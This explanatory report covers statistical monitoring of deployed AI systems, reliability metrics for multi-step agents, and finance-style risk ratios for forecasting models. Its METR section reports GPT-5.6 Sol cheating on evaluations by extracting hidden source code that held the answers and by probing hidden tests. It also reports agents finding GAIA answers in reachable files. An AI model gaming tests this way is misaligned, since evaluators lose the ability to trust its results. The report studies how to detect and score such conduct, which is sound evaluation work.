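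In the language-model test, Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions from several standard benchmarks. From step 200, the researchers added questions that a larger model had got wrong. The running risk passed the limit at step 280, and the two methods raised alarms at about steps 530 and 500. Even the faster method took about 300 steps to detect the change. The running average accounts for 80 of those steps, and statistical uncertainty for the other 220 or so. Better machine labels brought the average alarm forward from step 509, with labels from a 3-billion-parameter model, to step 450, with labels from GPT-4.1.

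The telecommunications test simulated a base station that decoded radio signals as the angle of their arrival changed. The phone sent occasional pilot symbols, whose correct values the station already knew, so true labels were easy to obtain. The decoder's own output served as the label for the other symbols. The prediction-powered method again raised the alarm earlier on average.

In the two tests with a stated crossing point, the method shortened the delay after that point by a modest 20% and 12%. The advantage may disappear for rare failures, because adding machine labels widens the range of values that a single period's estimate can take, and the bound has to allow for that wider range.

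Zhang and colleagues give approximate formulas for the delay. For a failure rate of 0.5%, an alarm level of 0.2%, 15 machine labels for each true one and a 20% allowance for the live bound, the formulas imply that supervised monitoring needs about 2,470 true labels. The prediction-powered method needs about 2,290 if the machine labels have a correlation of 0.8 with the true ones, but about 2,570 if the correlation is 0.6. A hospital should therefore measure how well the machine labels identify the failures it cares about before relying on them to save time.

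### When no outcomes are available

The simplest approach is to compare recent inputs with the test inputs and raise an alarm when they differ. Harmless changes will trigger many of these alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Only one distortion, moving the digit within the image, consistently pushed the error beyond their tolerance, although it was arguably the mildest to a human eye. In a test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. An input monitor could have raised an alarm for all of these changes.

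They also describe two well-separated classes of input, where the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. Despite this large shift, the error rate of the best classifier for the original mix would rise only from about 2% to 3%. Whether that increase is harmless depends on the tolerance, which an input monitor doesn't take into account.

Some methods look for one kind of change. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) detects a change in how common each class is without using true labels. It assumes the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. This assumption might hold in a flu season when more patients have flu but with the usual symptoms. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that a new variant or a partly effective vaccine could change the symptoms too, and unlabelled data can't rule that out.

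No method that uses only inputs and outputs can detect a pure concept shift, such as the new guideline for feverish infants. The inputs and outputs have the same distribution before and after the change, so any test is as likely to raise an alarm after the change as it was to raise a false alarm before it.

Input monitoring still helps find the cause of a problem. In the hospitals Kopanitsa studied, missing and late data accompanied the loss of calibration. Software can count missing fields the same day, long before patient outcomes are known.

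#### Estimating failures from the model's own confidence

If a model is well calibrated, its accuracy can be estimated directly from its confidence. When such a model assigns an average probability of 90% to its chosen answers, it is wrong about 10% of the time. But calibration can decline in use, as it did in Kopanitsa's study. For patients to whom System A gave an 80% risk, a monitor based on the model's confidence would estimate that 20% of predictions were wrong, while the fitted line implies about 35%.

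*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), by Amoukou and colleagues, extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test to data without outcomes by filling in the missing labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, its false-alarm guarantee depends on assumptions about the deployed model's calibration that are hard to check. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the one for supervised monitoring, although the two methods use similar mathematics. Zhang and colleagues add that label-free methods typically need many cases.

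Zhang and colleagues tested a related method by Schirmer and colleagues, which flags likely failures. If it flags 12% of cases in use and wrongly flagged 4% of cases in testing, it estimates that at least 8% of cases are failures. This estimate is valid only if any increase in wrongly flagged cases is no larger than the number of failures the method misses. A harmless change that makes many inputs look unfamiliar can break that condition and cause a false alarm. Under a concept shift, the method misses more failures, so the estimate remains valid but is too low to raise an alarm. In the image test, prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at step 760, while this method had raised none by the end of the test.

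#### Estimating accuracy from unfamiliar inputs

In *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) estimate accuracy from the share of inputs that differ from the training data. They measure that share with an out-of-distribution detector, which flags such inputs, and use it to reweight accuracy figures from earlier tests.

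The detector makes mistakes, so the share it flags needs correcting. Suppose it catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If it flags 22% of inputs, the true share of unfamiliar ones is (22 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 20%. If the AI system is 95% accurate on familiar inputs and 70% accurate on unfamiliar ones, its estimated overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

Across five image datasets with simulated changes, the estimates typically differed from the true accuracy by 1 to 10 percentage points. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues report that this consistently beat conventional evaluation. The estimates are accurate enough to reveal a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70%, but not to measure a failure rate of 0.1%. The method can also estimate expected loss instead of accuracy by assigning a loss to each kind of outcome, as the researchers show for a tool that outlines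 polyps in medical images.

The least reliable figure is the accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, because it was measured on whatever unfamiliar inputs the testers had. The detector may flag both blurred images and images from a new type of scanner, but the model may be accurate on only one of these. Experts could test the figure directly by checking a random sample of the flagged cases, which would take far fewer judgements than checking every case.

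### CENTRY and the attempt to diagnose the cause

An operator can't tell from an alarm what to repair. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose software that estimates a system's risk, attributes it to the data, the hardware or the model, and then adjusts the system. The software learns to predict the system's normal interactions. It measures the surprise of each new interaction as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it had assigned to that interaction.

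In the CENTRY example, an assistant that advises clinicians on medicines gives a confident answer without citing a source. CENTRY had assigned such answers a probability of 4%, so the surprise is −ln 0.04 = 3.2, above the chosen threshold of 2.5. CENTRY puts the probability of a raised data risk at 98%, then disables a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give another confident answer.

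Banerjee and Raju made up these numbers to illustrate the design, which they say they have not yet tested experimentally. Their mathematical guarantees also rely on restrictive assumptions. The theorem on detection delay assumes that the software has accurate information about the new conditions from the moment they begin, but getting that information is most of a detector's job. The theorem on false alarms limits the share of checks that raise a false alarm, but not the chance of ever having one. With a threshold three standard deviations above normal, the limit is about 0.56% of checks, or up to 49 false alarms a year with hourly checks.

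CENTRY can separate a data problem from a model problem only if the two affect the system's behaviour differently, and Banerjee and Raju accept that this may not be the case. They also stress that surprise is different from risk, since an unusual answer may be harmless. After a guideline change, the familiar answer would be wrong but would cause no surprise. CENTRY is still an untested design, and supervised monitoring has better support for operators who need a false-alarm guarantee.

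### Late outcomes and outcomes that the system changes

Outcomes may take weeks to arrive, even when the operator records every one. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method accepts outcomes that arrive in delayed batches, but the wait adds to the detection delay.

Late outcomes can also bias the recent failure rate. Suppose staff discover 60% of failures within a week and the rest within eight weeks. A count after one week then misses 40%, and a real rise could look like an improvement. Staff can avoid this by allowing every case the same time to produce an outcome. For an early warning, they could compare one-week counts with one-week counts from the original test, then use eight-week counts for the final figure. The early comparison works only if staff still discover failures as quickly as they did during the original test.

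A system's decisions can also change the outcomes. Suppose a hospital alert flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If staff treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the deteriorations, only 20 of the alerts appear correct in the records. If staff later prevent 40, the apparent accuracy of the alerts falls from 20% to 10%, although the model is as good as before. A monitor that uses those records could raise an alarm because patient care has improved. Clinicians can reduce this problem by judging whether each alert was justified from the patient's record at the time, without seeing what happened next.

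The hospital may have no outcome data for patients who never triggered an alert, but it can review a random sample of them to estimate how many emergencies were missed. Suppose reviewers check 2% of 49,000 such cases and find 4 missed emergencies among the 980. The estimated total is 4 / 0.02 = 200, with a 95% interval from about 55 to 510. A review of that size could detect a large rise in missed emergencies but would probably miss a doubling.

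## How should failures be measured for agents that take many steps?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a file system or an airline's booking software. A task may take dozens of steps, and a step can do harm that the final result doesn't reveal. Evaluators therefore need to examine the whole run, from the request to the final answer. They also have to decide how to score a run that reaches the right result in a forbidden way. In one test from June 2026, that decision changed the main estimate by a factor of more than 20.

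### A correct result can hide a failure

Suppose an airline's AI agent changes a booking as the caller asked but skips the identity check because the caller mentioned a booking reference. The caller was the customer, so no harm followed, but a stranger who guessed the reference could have changed the booking too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show why evaluators can't rely on results alone.

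τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, could count this run as a success. It compares the airline's database at the end of the run with the correct final state, and here the two match. To find the missing check, a person or another model has to read the log of the agent's actions.

### How errors compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. For 99% of such runs to succeed, each step would have to succeed 99.99% of the time.

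This calculation assumes that one bad step ruins the run, but agents can sometimes recover. If an agent repairs half of its errors, the failure rate per step falls to 0.5% and 61% of runs succeed.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose again that 1% of steps fail. If all the failures come from the 1% of runs in which the agent misreads the request and gets every step wrong, the other 99% of runs succeed. If every run instead contains exactly one bad step, no run succeeds. A 1% step failure rate is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0% to 99%, so evaluators have to measure the success of whole runs.

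The same problem affects the choice of exposure. An agent that takes an unauthorised action in 1 of every 1,000 tool calls, with 50 calls per run, could be doing so in anywhere from 0.1% to 5% of runs. An operator who wants to know how many customers are at risk needs the percentage of runs affected.

Steps may also become riskier as a run gets longer. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 became argumentative and invented facts in long conversations until Microsoft limited their length. A failure rate measured on short tasks would have predicted those failures poorly, even with the compounding formula.

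### Agents built on one model may fail together

Some systems run several agents on the same task and take a majority vote. If three agents each fail independently on 10% of tasks, at least two of them fail on 2.8% of tasks. But agents built on the same model are likely to share many weaknesses. If half of each agent's failures come from tasks that defeat all three, and the rest are independent, at least two fail on 5.8% of tasks. If all their failures coincide, the figure is 10%, the same as for a single agent.

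Rabanser and colleagues treat joint failure as an open research question and report no measurements of it. They point out that one agent's false statement can become the next agent's starting point, and that a monitoring agent can have the same limitations as the agents it supervises. An operator can check for shared limitations by running the agents separately on the same tasks. If two agents each fail on 10% of tasks and their failures are independent, both would fail on about 1% of tasks. A much higher rate would show that the second agent adds little protection.

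Failures that happen together can make the tail much worse without changing the average. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on any day. If the copies fail independently, the company has about one failure a day and practically never has ten. If they all depend on the same faulty update, the average is still one a day, but the company could have no failures for years and then 1,000 in one day.

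### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet suit agents, because there is no agreed definition of failure, no known mix of tasks and no fixed set of conditions. They instead measure four aspects of an agent's behaviour, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

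**Consistency** is how similar repeated attempts at a task are. Its main component uses *p̂*, the share of attempts at a task that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)².

With five attempts, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The full consistency score also covers how similar the agent's actions are and how much its costs vary.

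Consistency matters because two agents with the same success rate can be very different to work with. One might solve the same 60% of tasks every time, while another has a 60% chance on every task. The operator can avoid giving the first agent tasks it can't do. The second will succeed five times in a row on only 8% of tasks, and nobody can predict which ones.

The score gives a perfect 1 to an agent that always fails, and estimating it from five attempts makes agents look more consistent than they are. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, also reports an error in the original formula, which gave 0 to every task without a unanimous outcome. Correcting it raised the score for a task with four successes in five attempts from 0 to 0.36.

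**Robustness** is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The altered conditions were reworded instructions, changed data formats and tool failures. The tool-failure test starts a fault in 20% of calls, but it is milder than that rate suggests. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the agent has to handle a fault in only about 2% of calls.

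**Predictability** is how well an agent knows when it has succeeded. After each task the researchers ask for its confidence *c*, from 0 to 1, and compare that with the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

predictability = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)².

**Safety** combines how often an agent breaks a stated rule with how severe the violations are:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation).

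The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, without safety.

### Reliability against accuracy in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that have to browse the web and handle files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. These are five of the 15 agents on Princeton's page, with results for the two tests combined:

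| Accuracy | Reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Across all 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose rapidly over two years while reliability improved only slightly. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were hardly better at identifying which answers were wrong. Rewording the instructions still greatly reduced some newer models' accuracy.

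Even the small gain in reliability may come partly from higher accuracy. Predictability accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in reliability between the most and least accurate agents in the table. An agent that cannot tell which tasks it got right, but correctly states its overall success rate *a* every time, has a predictability of 1 − *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.84 at 80%. Predictability can therefore rise with accuracy even if the agent gets no better at recognising its own mistakes.

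Buyers need to see an agent's accuracy as well as its reliability, because a high reliability score doesn't mean that the agent is good at its job. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists two agents that both have a reliability of 0.82 on GAIA, though one has 25.7% accuracy and the other 76.2%. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier version of the study, explains that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails, while reliability concerns the nature of its failures.

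The researchers also acknowledge in the post that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. The researchers don't expect that, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the last. They estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before it stopped mattering that their remaining failures were unpredictable.

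Neither benchmark is nearly large enough to confirm such figures. By the rule of three, confirming 99.9% accuracy takes about 3,000 independent tasks without a failure. An agent that passed all 26 airline tasks could still have a failure rate of 11%, and repeating each task five times would add little evidence if the agent tends to repeat its mistakes.

### What the safety score leaves out

Suppose one agent breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always with the maximum severity of 1.0, and another breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, always with the minimum severity of 0.25. Both have a safety score of 0.99, because their average severity per task is the same (0.01 × 1.0 = 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01). Conditional value at risk would distinguish them, because the average severity of the worst 1% of tasks is 1.0 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second.

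The scale gives severe violations less weight than most operators would. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each violation from 0 to 10, and the researchers convert the ratings into weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Permanent loss of a company's data counts as only four times as bad as a wrong output that does little harm. Exposure of personal data, which GPT-4o's instructions place between 6 and 8, has a weight of 0.5. If one task contains several violations, only the worst counts.

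Two of Princeton's pages show why the parts of the safety score are more useful than the total. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports a score of 0.55, and the *GPT-5.2* page reports 0.97. GPT-5.2, the newer model, broke a rule in 5% of tasks, compared with 64% for Claude 3 Haiku, but its violations were almost as severe on average (0.63 compared with 0.70).

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because high scores elsewhere could hide rare catastrophes. For example, Claude 3 Haiku has an overall reliability of 0.70 on the airline tasks, and including its safety score would lower that only to 0.66. The researchers prefer to treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint, although they don't specify a minimum score.

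This reasoning is sound, but it also applies to the safety score, which is an average over tasks. Their example of a hidden danger is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. That agent's safety score would be 0.99. An operator who wants a hard constraint should set it on the rate of severe violations.

The GAIA results also raise doubts about the judge. All 15 agents have a safety score of 0.99 or 1.00 on GAIA, even though one of the rules forbids stating false information as fact and one agent answered only 12.9% of questions correctly. Some wrong answers may have been blanks or cautious guesses, but probably either the judge seldom applied the rule or the published scores don't include it. Nearly all the useful evidence on safety therefore comes from the 26 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues list the language-model judge as a limitation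 of the study and plan to compare it with human judgement.

### ToolChain-CRC and thresholds for whole runs

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) proposes a way to decide which runs to accept and which to interrupt. It applies conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses past cases to choose a threshold, keeping the average loss on the next case below a target. Each case is a whole run, including the documents the agent retrieved and the tools it called.

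The software gives each step a risk score from 0 to 1, for example from a check on whether a retrieved document supports the answer. It then combines the scores:

run score = 1 − (1 − *S*₁)(1 − *S*₂)…(1 − *S*ₙ).

If three steps score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the run score is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.316. When the score exceeds a threshold λ, the system intervenes by retrieving again, calling a safer tool, declining to answer or handing the case to a person.

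To set λ, the operator needs *n* past runs that somebody has audited for failures at any step. A run has a loss of 1 if the system would have accepted it and it failed, and 0 otherwise. The operator chooses the highest λ for which

(1 + total loss) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target. With 999 past runs and a target of 8%, the threshold may let through at most 79 failures. A target of 0.1% would need at least 999 audited runs and a threshold that let through no failures at all.

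The guarantee doesn't require independent steps, although the formula for the run score looks as if it does. The operator sets the threshold from the outcomes of complete runs, so the guarantee holds even if one error causes the next. But the past and future runs must be exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same mix of tasks and conditions.

When conditions drift, the method gives more weight to past runs that resemble current ones. The guarantee then becomes approximate, with an allowance for the remaining difference between past and current runs. In one of Opoku and Banahene's tests, the typical estimated allowance was 0.675. Added to a target of 0.08, it brings the total to 0.755, which barely constrains the failure rate. They present the size of the allowance as a warning that the old runs no longer provide enough support.

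Their most realistic test used an agent that searched passages from SQuAD, a public question-answering dataset, and sometimes called a tool that counts. Halfway through, they made retrieval harder and added more tool tasks. The target was 0.08:

| Basis for the threshold | Accepted failures, as a share of all runs after the change |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.355 |
| Prompt and retrieval only | 0.145 |
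| Whole run, fixed | 0.229 |
| Whole run, adjusted for drift (ToolChain-CRC) | 0.055 |

Only ToolChain-CRC met the target, but it did so by intervening in 86.4% of runs. It accepted the other 13.6%, and accepted runs that failed made up 5.5% of all runs, so about 40% of the runs it accepted had failed. The method controls the chance that a run is both accepted and wrong, which is zero for a system that never accepts anything. A customer who receives an answer would care more about the failure rate among accepted runs.

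However, the method did more than refuse at random. Retrieval alone failed in 91.4% of runs after the change, so a random 13.6% of runs would have included failures amounting to at least 12.4% of all runs. In an easier question-answering test, calibrating on the whole run cut the rate of accepted failures from 12.2% to 1.0% while intervening almost as often. The fixed version did equally well on this test, which suggests that most of the gain came from checking retrieval as well as the final answer.

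An intervention can also come too late. If an agent sends an unauthorised refund at step 3 and the software stops it at step 5, the formula still counts no loss. Opoku and Banahene include a sequential alarm that can stop a run early, but software has to check an irreversible action before the agent takes it. They haven't tested the method on a production language-model agent, and its results depend on the quality of the risk scores and audits.

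### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that length means the time a human expert would need, and that METR fits a curve relating success to length. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

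| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

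Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 15 and cheats on 25. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 85% if cheating counts as success. The effect on a time horizon can be much larger, because extra successes on the longest tasks push the estimate beyond the range of the test. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set were eight hours or longer, and discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks (METR, 2026).

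The rule also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would be far above both. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, but judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

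None of the rules is right for every purpose. An agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can underestimate its ability. In a record of failures in use, cheating is clearly a failure, and may be more serious than an honest wrong answer. Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by publishing separate counts of honest successes, honest failures and detected cheating runs, although undetected cheating would still count as success.

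Another option is to remove the opportunity to cheat and run the test again. Princeton's researchers found that agents could reach the correct GAIA answers in a file on the test system or on public websites, and they blocked access to both. A repeat test better measures what an agent can do without cheating, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent would behave in a company that left such files within reach.

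## What do investment performance ratios show when applied to AI systems?

Investment performance ratios show how steadily an AI system outperforms a chosen benchmark. They can distinguish between two systems with the same average gain if one occasionally does very badly. But they don't show how much total harm a system does. A system with rare, severe failures also looks best on these ratios just before its first such failure.

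### How forecast errors become returns

An investment's return is an amount of money, but an AI system usually has no return until somebody defines one. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, compares a forecasting model with a benchmark, such as a simple formula. The return in period *t* is

*r*ₜ = benchmark's loss − model's loss.

The loss might be the squared error of the forecast. If the benchmark's loss is 5 and the model's is 3, the return is 2. A negative return means the user would have done better with the benchmark.

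Goulet Coulombe then applies four measures that investors use:

- Sharpe ratio = average return / standard deviation of the returns.
- Sortino ratio = average return / √(average of min(*r*ₜ, 0)²). The denominator includes only the shortfalls, and a period without a shortfall counts as zero.
- Omega ratio = total gains / total shortfalls.
- Maximum drawdown = the largest fall in the cumulative return from an earlier peak. The cumulative return starts at zero.

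### Two systems with the same average gain

Suppose that over ten months, system A alternates between monthly gains of 2 and 1, while system B gains 3 in each of nine months and loses 12 in the other. Both have an average monthly return of 1.5.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.85 | 0.32 |
| Sortino ratio | Undefined | 0.40 |
| Omega ratio | Undefined | 2.25 |
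| Maximum drawdown | 0 | 12 |

The standard deviation is 0.53 for A and 4.74 for B, which accounts for the gap in their Sharpe ratios. B's Sortino ratio is 1.5 / √(12² / 10) = 0.40, and its Omega ratio is 27 / 12 = 2.25. A has no shortfalls, so calculating its Sortino and Omega ratios would require dividing by zero. This is a practical problem because a good system often has no shortfalls in a short record.

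If B's bad month comes last, then after nine months B has an average return of 3 with no variation, while A's average is about 1.6, so B looks both better and steadier. Neither system has had a shortfall yet, so the Sortino ratio, the Omega ratio and drawdown don't distinguish them. If B has a 10% chance of a bad result each month, 39% of nine-month records would contain no bad month, and no ratio can correct for a failure that isn't in the record.

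Of the four measures, only drawdown depends on the order of events. If B lost 6 in each of two months instead of 12 in one, its drawdown would be 12 if those months were consecutive but 6 if they were half a year apart. The other three measures would be the same in both cases.

#### The link to a standard test of forecast accuracy

Statisticians already use a close relative of the Sharpe ratio. The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether one forecast is more accurate than another on average, by dividing the average return by its standard error. If the returns in different periods are uncorrelated, then over *T* periods

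Diebold–Mariano statistic = √*T* × Sharpe ratio.

By this formula, the statistic is 9.0 for A and 1.0 for B. A value above about 2 usually counts as evidence of a real improvement, so B's record isn't enough to show that it is better than the benchmark, even though it gained in nine months out of ten.

The full test also allows for correlation between periods. If bad months tend to follow each other, the standard error rises and the statistic moves towards zero. Goulet Coulombe argues that this suits central banks, for which a long run of bad forecasts is worse than the same errors scattered over several years. But if a model's average return is negative, persistent failure makes the statistic less negative, so the model scores better when it should score worse.

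### What the ratios leave out

The Sharpe ratio has no units, as *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out, because the division cancels them. The Sortino and Omega ratios have no units either. If every gain and loss in B's record were 100 times as large, all three ratios would stay the same, while the drawdown would rise from 12 to 1,200. The ratios therefore don't show whether the bad month consisted of typing errors or deaths.

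A large gain can lower the Sharpe ratio. If A had gained 20 instead of 1 in one month, it would have done at least as well in every month, but its Sharpe ratio would have fallen from 2.85 to 0.58. Nitsure and colleagues warn about this kind of conflict with stochastic dominance. The Sortino ratio avoids this conflict by ignoring variation among the gains.

All four measures also depend on the benchmark. Suppose a vendor compares B with a weaker benchmark whose loss is 2 higher every month. B's returns become 5 and −10, its Sharpe ratio rises from 0.32 to 0.74, and its Omega ratio doubles to 4.5, although B has not changed. Failures that the system shares with the benchmark do not appear in the returns. If a triage model and the nurse used as its benchmark both send the same stroke patient home, the return for that case is zero.

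Liu and Vicente (2021), in *The Sharpe predictor for fairness in machine learning*, met a similar problem with a different translation, in which accuracy is the return and unfairness between groups is the risk. They look for the model with the highest value of

(reference loss − model's loss) / unfairness.

In finance, the reference is a risk-free investment. Liu and Vicente had no real equivalent, so they set the reference loss by hand at 0.37. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.30 and an unfairness of 2, while a fairer model has a loss of 0.34 and an unfairness of 1. With a reference of 0.37, the more accurate model has the higher ratio, 0.035 to 0.030, but raising the reference to 0.39 puts the fairer model ahead, 0.050 to 0.045.

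### Machine learning against professional forecasters

Goulet Coulombe's main test compares machine-learning models with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using the median of the professionals' predictions. The benchmark is a formula that predicts each figure from its own last four values. These are results for forecasts of American GDP growth one quarter ahead, from 2007 to 2019:

| Forecaster | Average reduction in squared error | Sharpe | Sortino | Omega |
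|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 29% | 0.44 | 2.85 | 4.03 |
| Neural network | 21% | 0.30 | 1.09 | 2.22 |
| TabPFN | 20% | 0.35 | 1.18 | 2.40 |
| Professional forecasters | 19% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 3.78 |
| Ridge regression | 17% | 0.39 | 1.01 | 2.61 |
| Random forest | 13% | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.69 |

The neural network and TabPFN (a model trained in advance on millions of synthetic datasets) beat the professionals on average error but score lower on all three ratios. Kernel ridge regression, a flexible regression method, beats the professionals on everything except the Sharpe ratio. Its shortfalls are about the same size as the professionals', but its gains vary more, and the Sharpe ratio counts that variation as risk.

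The professionals' lead over kernel ridge regression on the Sharpe ratio is too small to matter. With 51 quarters of data, a Sharpe ratio of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.15, even if the quarters are independent. The highest Diebold–Mariano statistic in the group is 1.56, so none of these forecasters was clearly better than the simple formula. Similar difficulties arise in finance, where *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026) corrected the Sharpe ratios of machine-learning portfolios for errors in the underlying forecasts. The ratios generally changed little, but the confidence intervals and test results could change substantially.

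The ranking also depends on the error measure. With absolute error instead of squared error, ridge regression overtakes the professionals on the average and on all three ratios, because squaring gives more weight to the largest errors. In another of Goulet Coulombe's comparisons, BART, a tree-based model, had the highest Sharpe ratio of six models for single-number forecasts. When models were scored on the probability they had assigned to the actual outcome, BART did 48% worse than its benchmark on average.

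Forecasts of unemployment a year ahead provide the clearest case for adjusting for risk. A random forest reduced squared error by 20% and a neural network by 18%, so they were nearly equal on average. But their Sortino ratios were 4.82 and 0.51, because the neural network's shortfalls were much larger. A central bank choosing between them would have good reason to prefer the random forest.

Drawdowns might have added to this comparison, but some of the published figures don't fit Goulet Coulombe's formula. For GDP one quarter ahead, the professionals' largest drawdown is listed as 0.13, but their other ratios imply at least one quarterly shortfall of about 0.16.

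Goulet Coulombe concludes that professional forecasters are hard to beat because they rarely fail badly, which fairly describes their GDP and inflation forecasts before the pandemic. But from 2021 to early 2025, their squared error for inflation one quarter ahead was about two and a half times the benchmark's. Like system B, they had a good record until conditions changed. The later period covers only 17 quarters, and Goulet Coulombe treats ratios from such short records as suggestive.

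#### When adjusting for risk changes little

Goulet Coulombe got a different result with the 48,000 monthly data series from the M4 competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods. The ratios were calculated across series instead of across time, so a shortfall here is a series on which a method did worse than a naive forecast.

The winning method, a hybrid of a neural network and a traditional smoothing formula, reduced one common error measure by 11.6% on average and had the highest Sharpe ratio, at 0.16. The other 14 methods also rank in the same order on both measures, apart from ties, because all 15 had nearly the same standard deviation, between 71 and 78 percentage points. Dividing by nearly the same number hardly changes a ranking, so risk adjustment is useful only when systems differ in how much their results vary.

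Goulet Coulombe adds an Edge Ratio, which compares a model with the best of its rivals in each period, so a model that always comes second scores zero. One erratic model scored 0.85 even though it did slightly worse than the benchmark on GDP. Kernel ridge regression scored 0.02 because it was steady but almost never the best. An operator with several models could benefit from the erratic one, but only by knowing in advance when to use it.

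### Chakraborty's proposal for clinical AI

Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, borrows from finance in another way. The paper proposes that hospitals and regulators keep checking an AI system after approval and set limits on three quantities:

- calibration error at each point in time, which is the average gap between predicted and actual risk
- CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases
- cumulative regret, which is the total extra loss compared with the best possible decisions.

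In Chakraborty's simulated 12-month example, AUC stays near 0.83 while calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.12 and CVaR at 95% rises from 0.08 to 0.28. Both exceed their safety limits by month 6, so monitoring them would flag a system that would pass a test of AUC. Chakraborty doesn't test the method on a real deployment. The simulation changes how common the outcome is, which alone can't affect AUC because AUC only compares patients who have the outcome with those who don't. The steady AUC is therefore probably a result of how Chakraborty set up the simulation.

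Calibration has the best support of the three. It got worse in all four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, and in most of them it did so before AUC fell much. CVaR needs a clearer definition before a regulator could use it. Chakraborty's formula averages over the tail of all cases, but the accompanying text describes the worst 5% of "prediction failures", and these two averages can move in opposite directions.

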